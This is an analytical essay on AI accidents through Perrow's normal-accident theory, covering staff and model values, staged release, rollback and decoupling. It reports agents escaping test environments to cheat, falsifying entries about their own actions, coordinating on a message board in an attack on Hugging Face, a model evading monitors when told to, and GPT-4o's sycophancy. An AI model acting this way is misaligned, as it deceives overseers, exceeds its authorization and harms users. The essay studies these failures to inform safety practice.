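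The evidence for this division has some gaps. METR's team had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. OpenAI's handling of the earlier warnings was outside the team's remit, and the account of those warnings comes from OpenAI alone. Agents had also falsified some entries about their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though all the falsifications that METR found were small tests. These falsifications are a new version of Perrow's problem of indirect information, because the misleading indicator light at Three Mile Island did not involve deliberate deception.

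### Similar incidents at other developers

Other companies have had such incidents too, which makes OpenAI's own management a less natural explanation for them. The Decoder reports, citing METR, that Anthropic had described similar cases in which agents escaped from isolated test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. The Decoder also notes that agents from other companies have used improvised message boards.

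This repetition makes the incidents look less like rare coincidences and more like Downer's epistemic accidents, which recur wherever people rely on the same false belief. Test designers at several companies seem to have relied on the false belief that an agent will stay within its task and test environment. If so, correcting that one belief should prevent many incidents.

Shared tests can also spread a fault between competing companies. ExploitGym's creators estimate that agents cannot complete 30 to 40 percent of its tasks by the intended route. Any developer that uses the test unchanged gives its agents the same reason to look for another way. Similarly, a contractor that sets up tests for two developers could expose both with one configuration mistake. A clean result from a second company is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two companies' tests are not independent.

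The number of incidents does not show how often they happen. Developers run enormous numbers of tests, and dozens of incidents could mean one in a thousand runs or one in a hundred million. A company that searches its old records carefully, as OpenAI did after July, will also appear to have more incidents than one that has never searched.

### How far the analogy with a nuclear plant holds

The best argument against applying Perrow's theory to AI is that people can pause, copy and restore software. A program stops when its computer stops, whereas a reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown. If a new version of a program behaves badly, its developer can go back to the old one. Engineers can also copy an agent and rerun it under the same conditions, which nobody could do with the reactor at Three Mile Island. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts, each including the agent's step-by-step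 reasoning, while investigators of other accidents often have to rely on witnesses' memories. On this view, AI belongs with universities among complex but loosely coupled systems, which often produce surprises but rarely disasters.

The argument correctly describes what developers could do, but it assumes they know when to act and which copies to stop. OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym tests soon after investigating the alert of July 19. By July 23 staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of models involved, but on July 29 they found another version and had to shut that down too. The ease of copying models helps investigators, but it also means a fault can persist in more places.

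Restoring an earlier version of software does not undo its effects on the outside world, such as when an agent sends a payment, publishes a password or damages a machine. OpenAI could delete its agents' accounts and rebuild its own systems, but it could not undo the access the agents had already had to Hugging Face's data. Such harms have been modest so far. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, and the July attack did not approach what Perrow meant by catastrophic potential.

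The difference from a nuclear plant still matters because it affects what a developer can change. The owners of Three Mile Island could not have given the operators fifteen minutes instead of two without replacing the steam generators or redesigning much of the plant. An AI developer can add an hour's delay before an agent's work reaches other agents, often by changing a few lines of code. The developer will lose some speed, which is a real disadvantage when its competitors do not wait. But tight coupling in AI is mostly a choice that developers can reverse, whereas they do not yet know how to remove the model's complexity.

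## Whether better values in staff or in models would prevent such accidents

Developers who cannot yet make their models simpler can still try to make their staff more careful or train the models to behave better. Staff values affect whether anyone notices a danger and stops work because of it, while the values trained into a model affect what its agents do in the meantime, often with nobody watching.

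### High-reliability advice for AI developers

The advice to run AI the way the Navy runs an aircraft carrier predates today's agents. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) drew three lessons from the five habits that Weick and his colleagues described in 1999.

One proposal was that people and software should form a single highly reliable team. The software would monitor its own behavior, the staff and the surroundings for anomalies and near misses. It would combine several different models, so that an error in one would not necessarily mislead the whole system, and it would identify which person to consult about each problem.

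Another lesson was that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organization cannot become highly reliable. Dietterich's example is face recognition by the South Wales police. At 15 public events, their system picked out 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91 percent of its alarms were wrong. He thought a police force could cope with this rate, about 180 alarms per event, by having people check each one, but that an officer with a face-recognizing body camera could not do so while confronting someone who may be armed. The two cases differ in the time available for checking, so Perrow could have given the same advice.

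Dietterich also wanted AI systems to monitor the staff for overconfidence and complacency, with the power to halt operations. But if nine halts in ten were false alarms, as his own police figures suggest they could be, managers would soon learn to override them, just as the operators of the Therac-25 learned to press "P".

He does not test these claims. His evidence is the older research on aircraft carriers, power grids and nuclear plants, plus a report that the Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. He gives no accident figures from before and after the change.

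### Permission to object

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) are more skeptical in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of how well a model classifies things). They value high-reliability practices and accept that team training can make work substantially safer. But they share Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. In their view, a good culture makes it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the objection changes the outcome only if the organization has already decided to accept a short-term loss when someone objects.

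Silicon Valley Bank had a risk department whose job was to find bad news, and its stress test showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss because rates had risen, and the sale set off the run that destroyed the bank.

Appointing an official critic may not help either. In experiments on teams, a devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues knew the dissent was only an exercise. Kroll and colleagues conclude that critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

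People with good values can also miss a danger altogether. American hospitals used a model to decide which patients needed extra care, and it estimated how ill people were from how much their treatment had cost. Less had been spent on Black patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had been explicitly worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would introduce it.

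The paper's most useful example comes from the technology industry, where engineers who keep large websites running often work with an "error budget". Suppose a company promises that its service will be available 99.9 percent of the time. The service can then be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and once outages have used up those minutes, new features have to wait. This rule helps an engineer more than permission to complain would, because managers agreed to the delay before they knew which product it would hold up. Managers can usually override the rule, but only through a deliberately awkward process that requires a written review.

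An AI developer could treat escapes from test environments the same way, stopping all tests of a given kind after a fixed number of escapes. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a limit to the comparison. A company loses customers when it has an outage, so its commercial interest largely coincides with its engineers' interest. An error budget also allows some failures, so it can be used for near misses but not for catastrophes.

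Kroll and colleagues draw on the literature about past disasters and collected no data on AI developers. They also disagree with Perrow about what that literature shows. They call it a misconception that disasters like Chernobyl and Challenger were freak results of unforeseeable interactions, since people knew of the hazards and did not act. Perrow would agree about those two cases. But they extend the point to Three Mile Island, where it is much more doubtful, and elsewhere they cite Perrow for the claim that parts working correctly can combine to cause a disaster. If most hazards are known beforehand, organizations most need the authority to act on warnings, but that authority cannot help with a hazard nobody has recognized.

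### Drift without villains

Authority to act on warnings also loses its value if people gradually stop seeing them as warnings. Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in her study of the Challenger launch: a practice that breaks a safety norm comes to seem normal because nothing bad has happened yet. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to frontier developers. They describe four mechanisms:

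- Production pressure shifts the burden of proof. NASA's engineers once had to show that a launch was safe, and by 1986 those who wanted a delay had to show that it was unsafe.
- False assurance comes from past success. Each shuttle that returned with eroded O-rings made the next launch easier to approve, and each model released without a disaster may do the same for its successor.
- Structural secrecy means that the division of labor keeps information from the people who need it, without anyone intending to hide it.
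- Oversight loses its independence. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf, and AI developers mostly define and run their own safety tests.

None of these requires anyone to have bad values. The people who approved the Challenger launch believed it was safe. Small steps can also add up without a decision that anyone would remember. If each new model gets 5 percent less testing time than the one before, the tenth cut leaves about 60 percent of the original time, although nobody approved a cut of more than 5 percent. This is why Barkett and colleagues argue that a company can complete every step of its safety process and still drift toward failure.

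Their evidence is weaker than their argument. They chose three famous disasters because the records were good, and they say that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in an accident. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in all five industries it covered. But the review looked at studies of the normalization of deviance, so it was unlikely to include many industries without it. For AI companies, they point to departing safety researchers and revised safety policies, but concede that "consistency is not proof". The same facts also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions.

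They propose a way to tell learning from drift. A company that is learning should change its safety policies when new information about risk arrives, while one that is drifting should loosen them when competitors advance. By this test, Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to make its pause conditional on a lead over competitors looks like drift, and OpenAI's tighter isolation and monitoring after the Hugging Face attack looks like learning. Two examples are too few to establish a trend, but anyone could apply the same test to the whole public history of these policies.

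Barkett and colleagues also recommend that every formal safety objection get a written answer and go to someone outside the chain of managers who want to ship. That would have been useful at OpenAI in early July, when tests resumed two days after staff found that somebody had taken control of a shared service. The company had people who cared about security, but it had no rule that kept the tests paused until somebody had explained the intrusion.

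### Rivals who inspect each other

A company may need outsiders to notice that its safety standards are slipping. Two opinion articles recommend that AI developers copy the American nuclear industry, which set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Experts from each company inspect the others' plants. According to the Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), the arrangement has made the industry safer and more profitable, though the writer sits on the institute's advisory board and gives no accident rates.

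Neither article relies on better values to prevent accidents. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* stresses that nuclear power became safer because one firm's accident hurt all the companies and led them to cooperate, not because everyone in the industry turned benevolent. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979.

It is unclear whether AI companies are tied together in the same way. A serious accident at one developer might turn the public against all of them, or it might send customers to its rivals. The Los Angeles Times article adds that industries police themselves partly because they fear harsher policing by the government, and its writer doubts that American AI companies still have that fear. Peer inspectors would also see trade secrets. The writer therefore suggests hiring independent engineers, who would need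 good salaries because the companies want them too.

Inspection of this kind would help most with drift, since a visitor has not spent years getting used to the local shortcuts. It would help less with beliefs that the whole industry shares. Before 1979, visitors from another nuclear plant would probably have approved of training operators not to let the pressurizer fill.

### The same premises in every copy

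Weick thought a strong culture lets an organization centralize the premises of decisions while leaving the decisions themselves to its staff. Training a model's values resembles this. Developers show the model examples of good and bad behavior and reward the good, and some also train it on a written set of principles, often called a constitution. They want the model to make acceptable decisions in situations nobody wrote a rule for.

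In some respects, training a model produces the culture that Sagan thought only an army could create. Every copy of a model has gone through the same training, so if that training teaches it not to enter other people's systems, all of its copies learn this. New staff may bring habits from a previous employer, which copies of a model don't have. An aircraft carrier also has to teach its shared premises again as its crew changes, while a developer can start a thousand more agents with the same values in minutes.

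Copies of one model also share every mistake in it. Weick wanted crews whose members knew and noticed different things, and copies of a model differ much less. A shared mistake can make many systems fail at once, as has happened with ordinary software. In 2024 a badly formatted update to a widely used security program simultaneously stopped many computers that had different owners and did different jobs but ran the same code. The failures disrupted transport and financial markets.

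However, identical training does not make agents behave identically. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran the same model, but a few on the message board refused to join. An agent's behavior also depends on its task and the messages it has read. This variation gives some protection against a shared fault, but nobody designed it or can rely on it. It also means that an agent with good values may fail to act on them in some circumstances, such as when another agent encourages it to do otherwise.

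*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) points out that using one model to supervise another has the same weakness. Dietterich's mixture of different models would reduce this problem, though models from different companies may have learned from much the same text. Giving the supervisor different evidence may help more, because a supervisor that reads only an agent's account of its work can share the agent's misunderstanding. Network logs, for example, would show it where the agent actually connected.

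### Can well-behaved agents fail together?

Bisconti and colleagues make the bolder claim that a group of agents can fail even if every agent is well aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend. They list many ways this could happen. In a "false consensus", similar models agree too quickly on a wrong answer and become confident because they agree. In "cascading reliability loss", each agent builds on the previous agent's slightly wrong work. They also suggest measurements, such as the time an error takes to reach half the agents in a group.

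The paper argues for this claim but does not demonstrate it. It calls its list "conceptual and preliminary" and leaves the experiments for later. It does cite simulated markets in which separately trained trading agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Those simulations show that a group can behave in ways that testing one agent would not reveal. But an agent told to earn as much as possible is arguably following its instructions when it settles on high prices because they are profitable, so the fault may lie in the goal it was given.

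The Hugging Face attack is also an imperfect example, because many of the agents had already cheated on their tasks before they joined. It supports only the weaker claim that agents can behave much worse in a group than alone.

The Iberian blackout is better evidence, from outside AI, that a system can fail even when each part behaves well. Disconnecting was prudent for each generator, but it helped bring down the grid when many did it at once. The same could happen with AI agents if a developer trained them to stop work whenever they were unsure, and a hospital, its suppliers and its ambulance service all used them. One confusing data feed could make all the agents stop together, leaving patients without care even though each agent behaved as its developer wanted.

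Bisconti and colleagues propose giving groups of agents something like institutions. Some agents would make rules, others would interpret them, and all would rate one another's conduct. Agents with bad records would lose influence. Separating these roles is sensible, but the ratings would be reliable only if the raters were. If the agents on the Hugging Face message board had been rating each other, the few that refused to join the attack might have lost influence.

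### Consistent faults and erratic ones

So far this discussion has assumed that a model's bad behavior reflects something it has learned to want or believe. Some failures have no such pattern. The model does well on nine attempts and something senseless on the tenth. Statisticians separate the two by splitting the average squared error into bias and variance:

average squared error = (average output − correct output)² + variance of the outputs

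Suppose two models control the temperature of a storeroom, where the right setting is 20 degrees. One always sets it to 23. Its squared error is 9, all of it from bias. The other sets it to 17 half the time and 23 the other half. Its average squared error is also 9, but its average setting is 20, so all of the error comes from variance.

The two models need different remedies. Correcting the first model's false premise would fix every copy at once, but the second has no false premise to correct. Averaging nine independent runs of the second model would reduce its squared error from 9 to about 1, but averaging would not help the first. Averaging works for temperatures because nothing happens until the runs are finished. An agent acts during each run, so if it deletes a database on one run in ten, the other nine runs do not undo the deletion.

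Erratic errors also matter more as tasks get longer. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of a serious slip at each step, and the slips are independent, it has a 39 percent chance of at least one in 50 steps and an 87 percent chance in 200. An agent that notices and repairs its slips will do better. Good values may make an agent check its work more often, but checking limits the damage only if a slip can be caught before it takes effect.

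Real failures usually combine a consistent tendency with chance. For example, an agent may consistently look for shortcuts but only occasionally find a dangerous one. Developers can measure how much each contributes by running the same task many times, which a nuclear operator cannot do with a real emergency.

### Ten faults fixed out of ten

Developers can correct many of the faults they find, and AI agents may come to do much of this work. If a developer listed ten kinds of bad behavior and its researchers, human or automated, trained all ten out of a model, this achievement would show that the faults were not a permanent feature of the technology. It would also be evidence against the view that training cannot change how models behave.

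Fixing ten faults out of ten would not show that the next one is fixable. As with a clean accident record, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a method that fails on up to 26 percent of similar faults, and even that figure assumes that the next fault resembles the first ten. Researchers can list only faults that somebody has already recognized. They also need a test to check whether each fault is gone, but a system accident comes from a combination of failures for which nobody has written a test.

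Fixing the ten behaviors one at a time also leaves their combinations unexamined. Ten behaviors form 45 pairs, and correcting one can alter another. Training a model to finish what it starts may be safe, and so may training it to help its colleagues, but a model trained to do both might help another agent finish a task that should have been abandoned.

A passed test can mislead in another way. Bisconti and colleagues list the risk that models comply during evaluation and behave differently in use. Barkett and colleagues note that models have repeatedly done well on tests while showing worrying behavior that the tests were not designed to detect. A developer can reduce this problem by asking a separate team to write new tests after the repair, though these will still cover only what that team thinks of.

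Repairs are still worthwhile because each fault removed is one fewer that can combine with others to cause an accident. After Three Mile Island, the industry was right to fix the relief valves, even though the next accident might have started somewhere else.

### Which accidents values can prevent

Better values in models, like better training for nuclear plant staff, can make failures much rarer without ruling them out. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 agents, and better training lowers each one's chance of trying to break out of its test environment from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The developer can expect five attempts instead of 50, few enough for staff to investigate individually, but at least one is still almost certain.

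The importance of five escape attempts depends on what each can lead to. If the agents are isolated from one another, the attempts remain small, separate incidents, but if an agent that gets out can tell the rest how it did so, the first escape may be enough to cause a large one.

| Kind of accident | Better values in staff | Better values in models |
|---|---|---|
| Staff know of a hazard and carry on | Can prevent it, if somebody has the authority to stop work | Help only if the agents refuse to take part |
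| An agent knowingly breaks a rule | Can shorten it, through monitoring and honest reports | Can prevent much of it |
| An agent makes an erratic slip in a long task | Help by adding checks | Help a little |
| Everyone relies on the same false belief | Help if an outsider or a critic questions it | May repeat the belief in every copy |
| Several failures combine in a way nobody anticipated | Reduce the number of failures that could combine | Do the same, but leave the connections in place |

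Most AI incidents so far belong in the first two rows of the table. Staff had seen warnings before the Hugging Face attack, and the agents often recognized that they were going beyond their task. Better values in both staff and agents would have helped a great deal, and Perrow's theory gives no reason to neglect them. His argument becomes important as developers prevent more incidents of these kinds, because more of the remaining accidents will be ones in which careful people and well-trained agents all did what seemed right. Better values would do little to prevent those accidents, but developers can still limit how far the failures spread and how much of the damage is permanent.

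## Staged release, rollback and decoupling in AI deployment

A developer that cannot prevent every failure can still limit the damage. In a staged release, it gives a new model or update to a small group first and widens access as it gathers evidence, so fewer people are using the new version when faults are discovered. Rollback replaces the new version with the earlier one, which limits how long a fault can do harm. Decoupling, the remedy Perrow recommended, keeps a failure from spreading. None of these measures depends on predicting the fault, so they suit system accidents better than training against known mistakes does.

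### What a small first stage saves

A hypothetical example shows why staging helps. A service with 100 million users receives an update that harms 1 in 100,000 of them each day. Staff notice the problem after 30 harms and then need a day to restore the old version.

Suppose an update causes 1,000 harms a day when everyone has it, and staff notice the problem after 30 harms and need a day to reverse the update. If everyone gets it at once, staff notice after 43 minutes, but another 1,000 harms happen during the reversal, for a total of 1,030. If only 1 percent of users get it, it causes 10 harms a day. Staff then take three days to notice, but the reversal adds only 10 harms, for a total of 40.

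Let *n* be the number of harms staff need to see, *r* the daily harms at full release, *f* the share of users who have the update, and *d* the days needed to reverse it. Then

total harms = *n* + *r* × *f* × *d*

| Share of users in first stage | Time until staff notice | Harms before they notice | Harms during reversal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43 minutes | 30 | 1,000 | 1,030 |
| 10% | 7.2 hours | 30 | 100 | 130 |
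| 1% | 3 days | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 30 days | 30 | 1 | 31 |

A smaller stage reduces only the harms that occur while staff reverse the update, not the 30 they need to see first. If staff could restore the old version in an hour, even a full release would cause only about 72 harms. Very small stages bring little extra benefit. Going from 1 percent to 0.1 percent prevents 9 harms but takes 27 more days, while everyone else waits for the update. That wait matters a great deal for a security fix, though it may not for a new writing style.

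The calculation assumes that staff learn of every harm. If they learn of only one in ten, 300 people must be harmed before staff know of 30 cases, and the 1 percent stage has to last 30 days. If the company widens access after a week, 70 people have been harmed and staff know of only seven cases. The remaining 230 harms happen within six hours of the full release, and another 1,000 happen during the reversal. The total is 1,300, the same as without a stage.

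Staging is also less useful against catastrophes. In the example, the first harm comes after about two and a half hours in a 1 percent stage, versus a minute and a half in a full release. If that harm were a catastrophe, the stage would delay it by only a couple of hours. A rarer catastrophe would probably not occur during the stage. With a chance of one in a billion per user per day, a week-long 1 percent stage would pass without incident more than 99 percent of the time, and the full release would produce a catastrophe every ten days on average. Developers would get a warning during the stage only if smaller signs came first, such as attempts that a barrier blocked.

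### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that watches customers' computers for attacks. On July 19, 2024, the company released a Falcon update that crashed computers running Windows. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organizations that run critical services.

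CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes several small faults that did no harm separately. One part of the Falcon program expected 21 inputs, but another part supplied only 20. The tests accepted any value for the twenty-first, so they never revealed that it was missing. A separate checking program assumed that all 21 would be there, and nothing stopped Falcon from reading past the end of its list. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked because none needed the missing input, but the July 19 update did need it.

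This resembles a system accident, although a simple check on the length of the list would have prevented it. A staged release would have contained it even if nobody had understood the cause. CrowdStrike released changes to Falcon's code in stages, first to its staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent frequent updates about new threats without these stages so that it could respond quickly to attackers. The crashes were immediate and obvious, so a short stage would have been enough. If the company had sent the update to 1 percent of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

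Rollback helped much less. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that technicians generally had to fix each of the others by hand. Ten days later, about 99 percent of Falcon installations were running again.

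CrowdStrike now sends such updates to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, waiting at each step to collect data. Customers can also decide when their machines receive them, so a hospital can let others go first. Some customers still have to be among the first, and those who wait are without the newest protection.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on a small group, but the results were misleading. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

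OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The results of OpenAI's standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted its measurements over their impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

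The first stage of a release is useful only if the developer measures something that gets worse when the model does. OpenAI's trial measured approval, and people often approve of flattery, so the company was counting some of the harm as a benefit. A larger or longer trial would probably have made it more confident in its mistake. CrowdStrike did not have this problem, because a crashed computer is obviously a failure.

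The rollback went well. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI was trying not to cause new faults. OpenAI could do this because it controlled the computers running the model and still had the old version. It could not withdraw the advice that people had already received and perhaps acted on.

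Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements looked good.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was meant for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that access returned on July 1.

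The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same weaknesses. If this finding is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. But this account of the danger comes from Anthropic, which lost sales when the model was withdrawn. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government did not give details of its concern in its letter.

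The episode shows that a developer can very quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but that withdrawal is clumsy if the developer can only cut off everyone or no one. A developer that can switch off a single capability or a single group of users can act on weaker evidence, because a mistake does less harm. Fable 5 came closer to this when it returned. If a filter blocks a request, the older model Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The new filter stops the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

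### The pauses at OpenAI and the Astra releases

Developers can also stop work before a model reaches any customer. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it then restarted in stages. Smaller projects resumed first, under stricter controls. OpenAI held back a large training run until August 28 and kept some small experiments on hold after that.

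A pause reduces the risk of later accidents only through the changes a company makes during it. The changes OpenAI made in the summer did not prevent the escape of September 20, after which it paused again. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI barred its models from the internet before it resumed work. This is more promising than better monitoring alone, because an agent without an outside connection cannot misuse one. But it depends on the block working, which is uncertain because the September agent was not supposed to have internet access either.

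OpenAI slowed the development and release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of such concerns.

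OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organizations on September 3. Paying users and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group, including the US government, had access to the most powerful cybersecurity features. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would watch how this group used the features before giving them to more people.

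This arrangement is meant to let OpenAI learn from the first users and to give people who defend computer systems a head start on attackers. A few days is long enough to find common, obvious faults but too short to find rare or slow ones. The head start is useful even if no faults are found, because Astra can sometimes be tricked into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. In tests that tried to do this, it refused 91.5 percent of requests. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once 59 percent of the time. OpenAI has other filters behind the model's refusals, but keeping the most dangerous features away from most people is simpler than relying on every filter.

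OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools and can stop a task automatically. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. It is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than the older model. The developer may therefore face fewer harms but notice a smaller share of them, and a first release stage with few detected incidents would not show which effect was larger.

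In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The company said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what work it had done. By cancelling the release, OpenAI kept the promise it had made after the GPT-4o episode to block launches for problems of this kind.

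OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes intense competition with Anthropic, which was days from going public, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Waiting nearly two months was therefore a real sacrifice. This is only one case, though, and OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided what would count as passing.

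### Decoupling agents from what they could damage

Staging and rollback limit how many people a faulty model reaches and for how long, while decoupling limits what the model can do to them. A language model only produces text. Surrounding software, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, turns that text into actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. A developer can therefore limit these actions in the harness without understanding or retraining the model.

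One such limit is to give each agent separate credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. Suppose 100 agents each work on one of 100 databases, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of misusing its access. If they share a key that opens every database, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one agent misuses it and exposes all 100, so the average number exposed is 63. If each key opens only one database, the average is one. The agents are just as likely to misuse their access, but each misuse exposes only one database. Separate keys also let staff cut off one agent without stopping the others.

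Separate keys fail if agents can share them or reach where they are stored. They also take work to maintain, and busy staff may give an agent broad access to avoid repeated requests. A developer can counter this by making access expire unless someone renews it.

Limiting an agent's permissions works on the same principle. An agent that summarizes patients' records needs to read them but not to change them, and one that suggests payments need not be able to make them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety standards in other industries rank inherently safe design above added guards, and guards above instructions to users. Guards can fail, and people may ignore instructions. By that ranking, withholding the power to delete files is better than monitoring an agent for improper deletions, and both are better than telling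 it to be careful. But limiting permissions makes agents less useful, since customers buy them to do the work and not just to suggest it.

Where an agent must be able to do something irreversible, the harness can delay the final step. For example, a deleted file might stay in a holding area for a day before it is permanently erased. The right delay depends on how quickly people notice mistakes. If they take six hours on average, and the chance of noticing is the same in each hour, a one-hour delay saves about 15 percent of wrongly deleted files and a 24-hour delay saves about 98 percent. If better monitoring cuts the average to 15 minutes, a one-hour delay also saves about 98 percent. Developers can therefore recover some of the lost speed by improving their monitoring. A delay achieves nothing if nobody looks during it, as the unnoticed message board at OpenAI showed.

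Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, also propose checkpoints between agents. A planning agent would act on another model's output only after that output passed certain checks, and doubtful cases would go to a person or a simpler backup method. Monitoring software could also override the agents and return the whole system to its last safe state. These are research proposals that the paper does not test. Xing and Lin acknowledge that such protections use a lot of computing power and energy, and suggest reducing them when the risk is low. That is reasonable for known risks but less wise for system accidents, which often begin when everyone thinks the risk is low, as when routine work on a blocked pipe led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

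A system can return to a safe state only if it has one. In a 2026 opinion article in Digi.no, *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler*, Christian Agrell of the Norwegian certification company DNV describes a self-steering ship whose AI misreads its surroundings and chooses a dangerous course. Independent monitoring, fixed limits or a human can intervene, and the ship can go into a safe state if an important function fails. An AI agent writing a report can stop at any point, but one halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system may do more harm by stopping than by finishing, unless designers have divided the job into steps that are each safe to stop after.

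Customers can decouple themselves from one another by using different suppliers. If ten hospitals rely on the same AI model, they all lose it on the same day when it fails. If each used a different model, and every model failed one day in 1,000, the hospitals would lose the same total number of days. But the failures would come at different times, and a hospital in trouble could send patients to its neighbors. Variety replaces one large accident with ten small ones, although it does not make any single hospital safer. Perrow wanted this in systems that could do catastrophic harm.

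Software from different suppliers may still share components. While OpenAI's agents were testing its defenses, they found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that many kinds of web software use. The Straits Times reports that somebody had fixed the underlying cause in Brotli's source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but nobody had released a new version. Companies that had deliberately chosen different web software could still have had the same flaw for months after the source code was fixed.

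### Copies that nobody can recall

Rollback is impossible once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), because anyone can then download the model and run it on their own computers. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said of the GPT-4o update that if the model had been open source, "you can't roll these things back". A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it. At the rate in the earlier example, a million people who kept using the faulty copy would suffer 3,650 harms a year.

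Publishing a model in stages helps only until the last stage. In 2019 OpenAI worried that GPT-2, an early language model, could be misused, so it released increasingly large versions over nine months. It could have stopped at any point, but it could not have taken back a version it had already published. A more useful order is to offer a model through the developer's own servers first and publish the weights only after long use has revealed its faults.

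Published weights make decoupling easier. A company running its own copy of a model can keep using it after the developer withdraws it, and would have been unaffected by an order like the one against Fable 5. The company can also refuse an update until others have tried it. Whether publishing weights is the best choice therefore depends on the worst thing the model could do. Independence from the supplier may justify the loss of rollback for a model that might misjudge a user's mood, but it is hard to see how it could for one that can break into well-protected systems.

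### Customers who depend on the model

Rollback becomes harder as people come to rely on a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many ChatGPT users protested, and within days the company let paying customers use the old model again. Some users liked GPT-4o's warmth, which made the model hard to withdraw even after the sycophancy episode.

McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned companies not to expect a simple return to business as usual after the suspension, because the safeguards and terms of access had changed. Anthropic objected to recalling a product used by "hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow weakness. A large number of users strengthens the case for a recall, because more people are exposed to the fault, but it also means that a mistaken recall does more harm. A government or company will therefore want stronger evidence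 before recalling a widely used model, even though waiting for that evidence is most dangerous when so many people are exposed.

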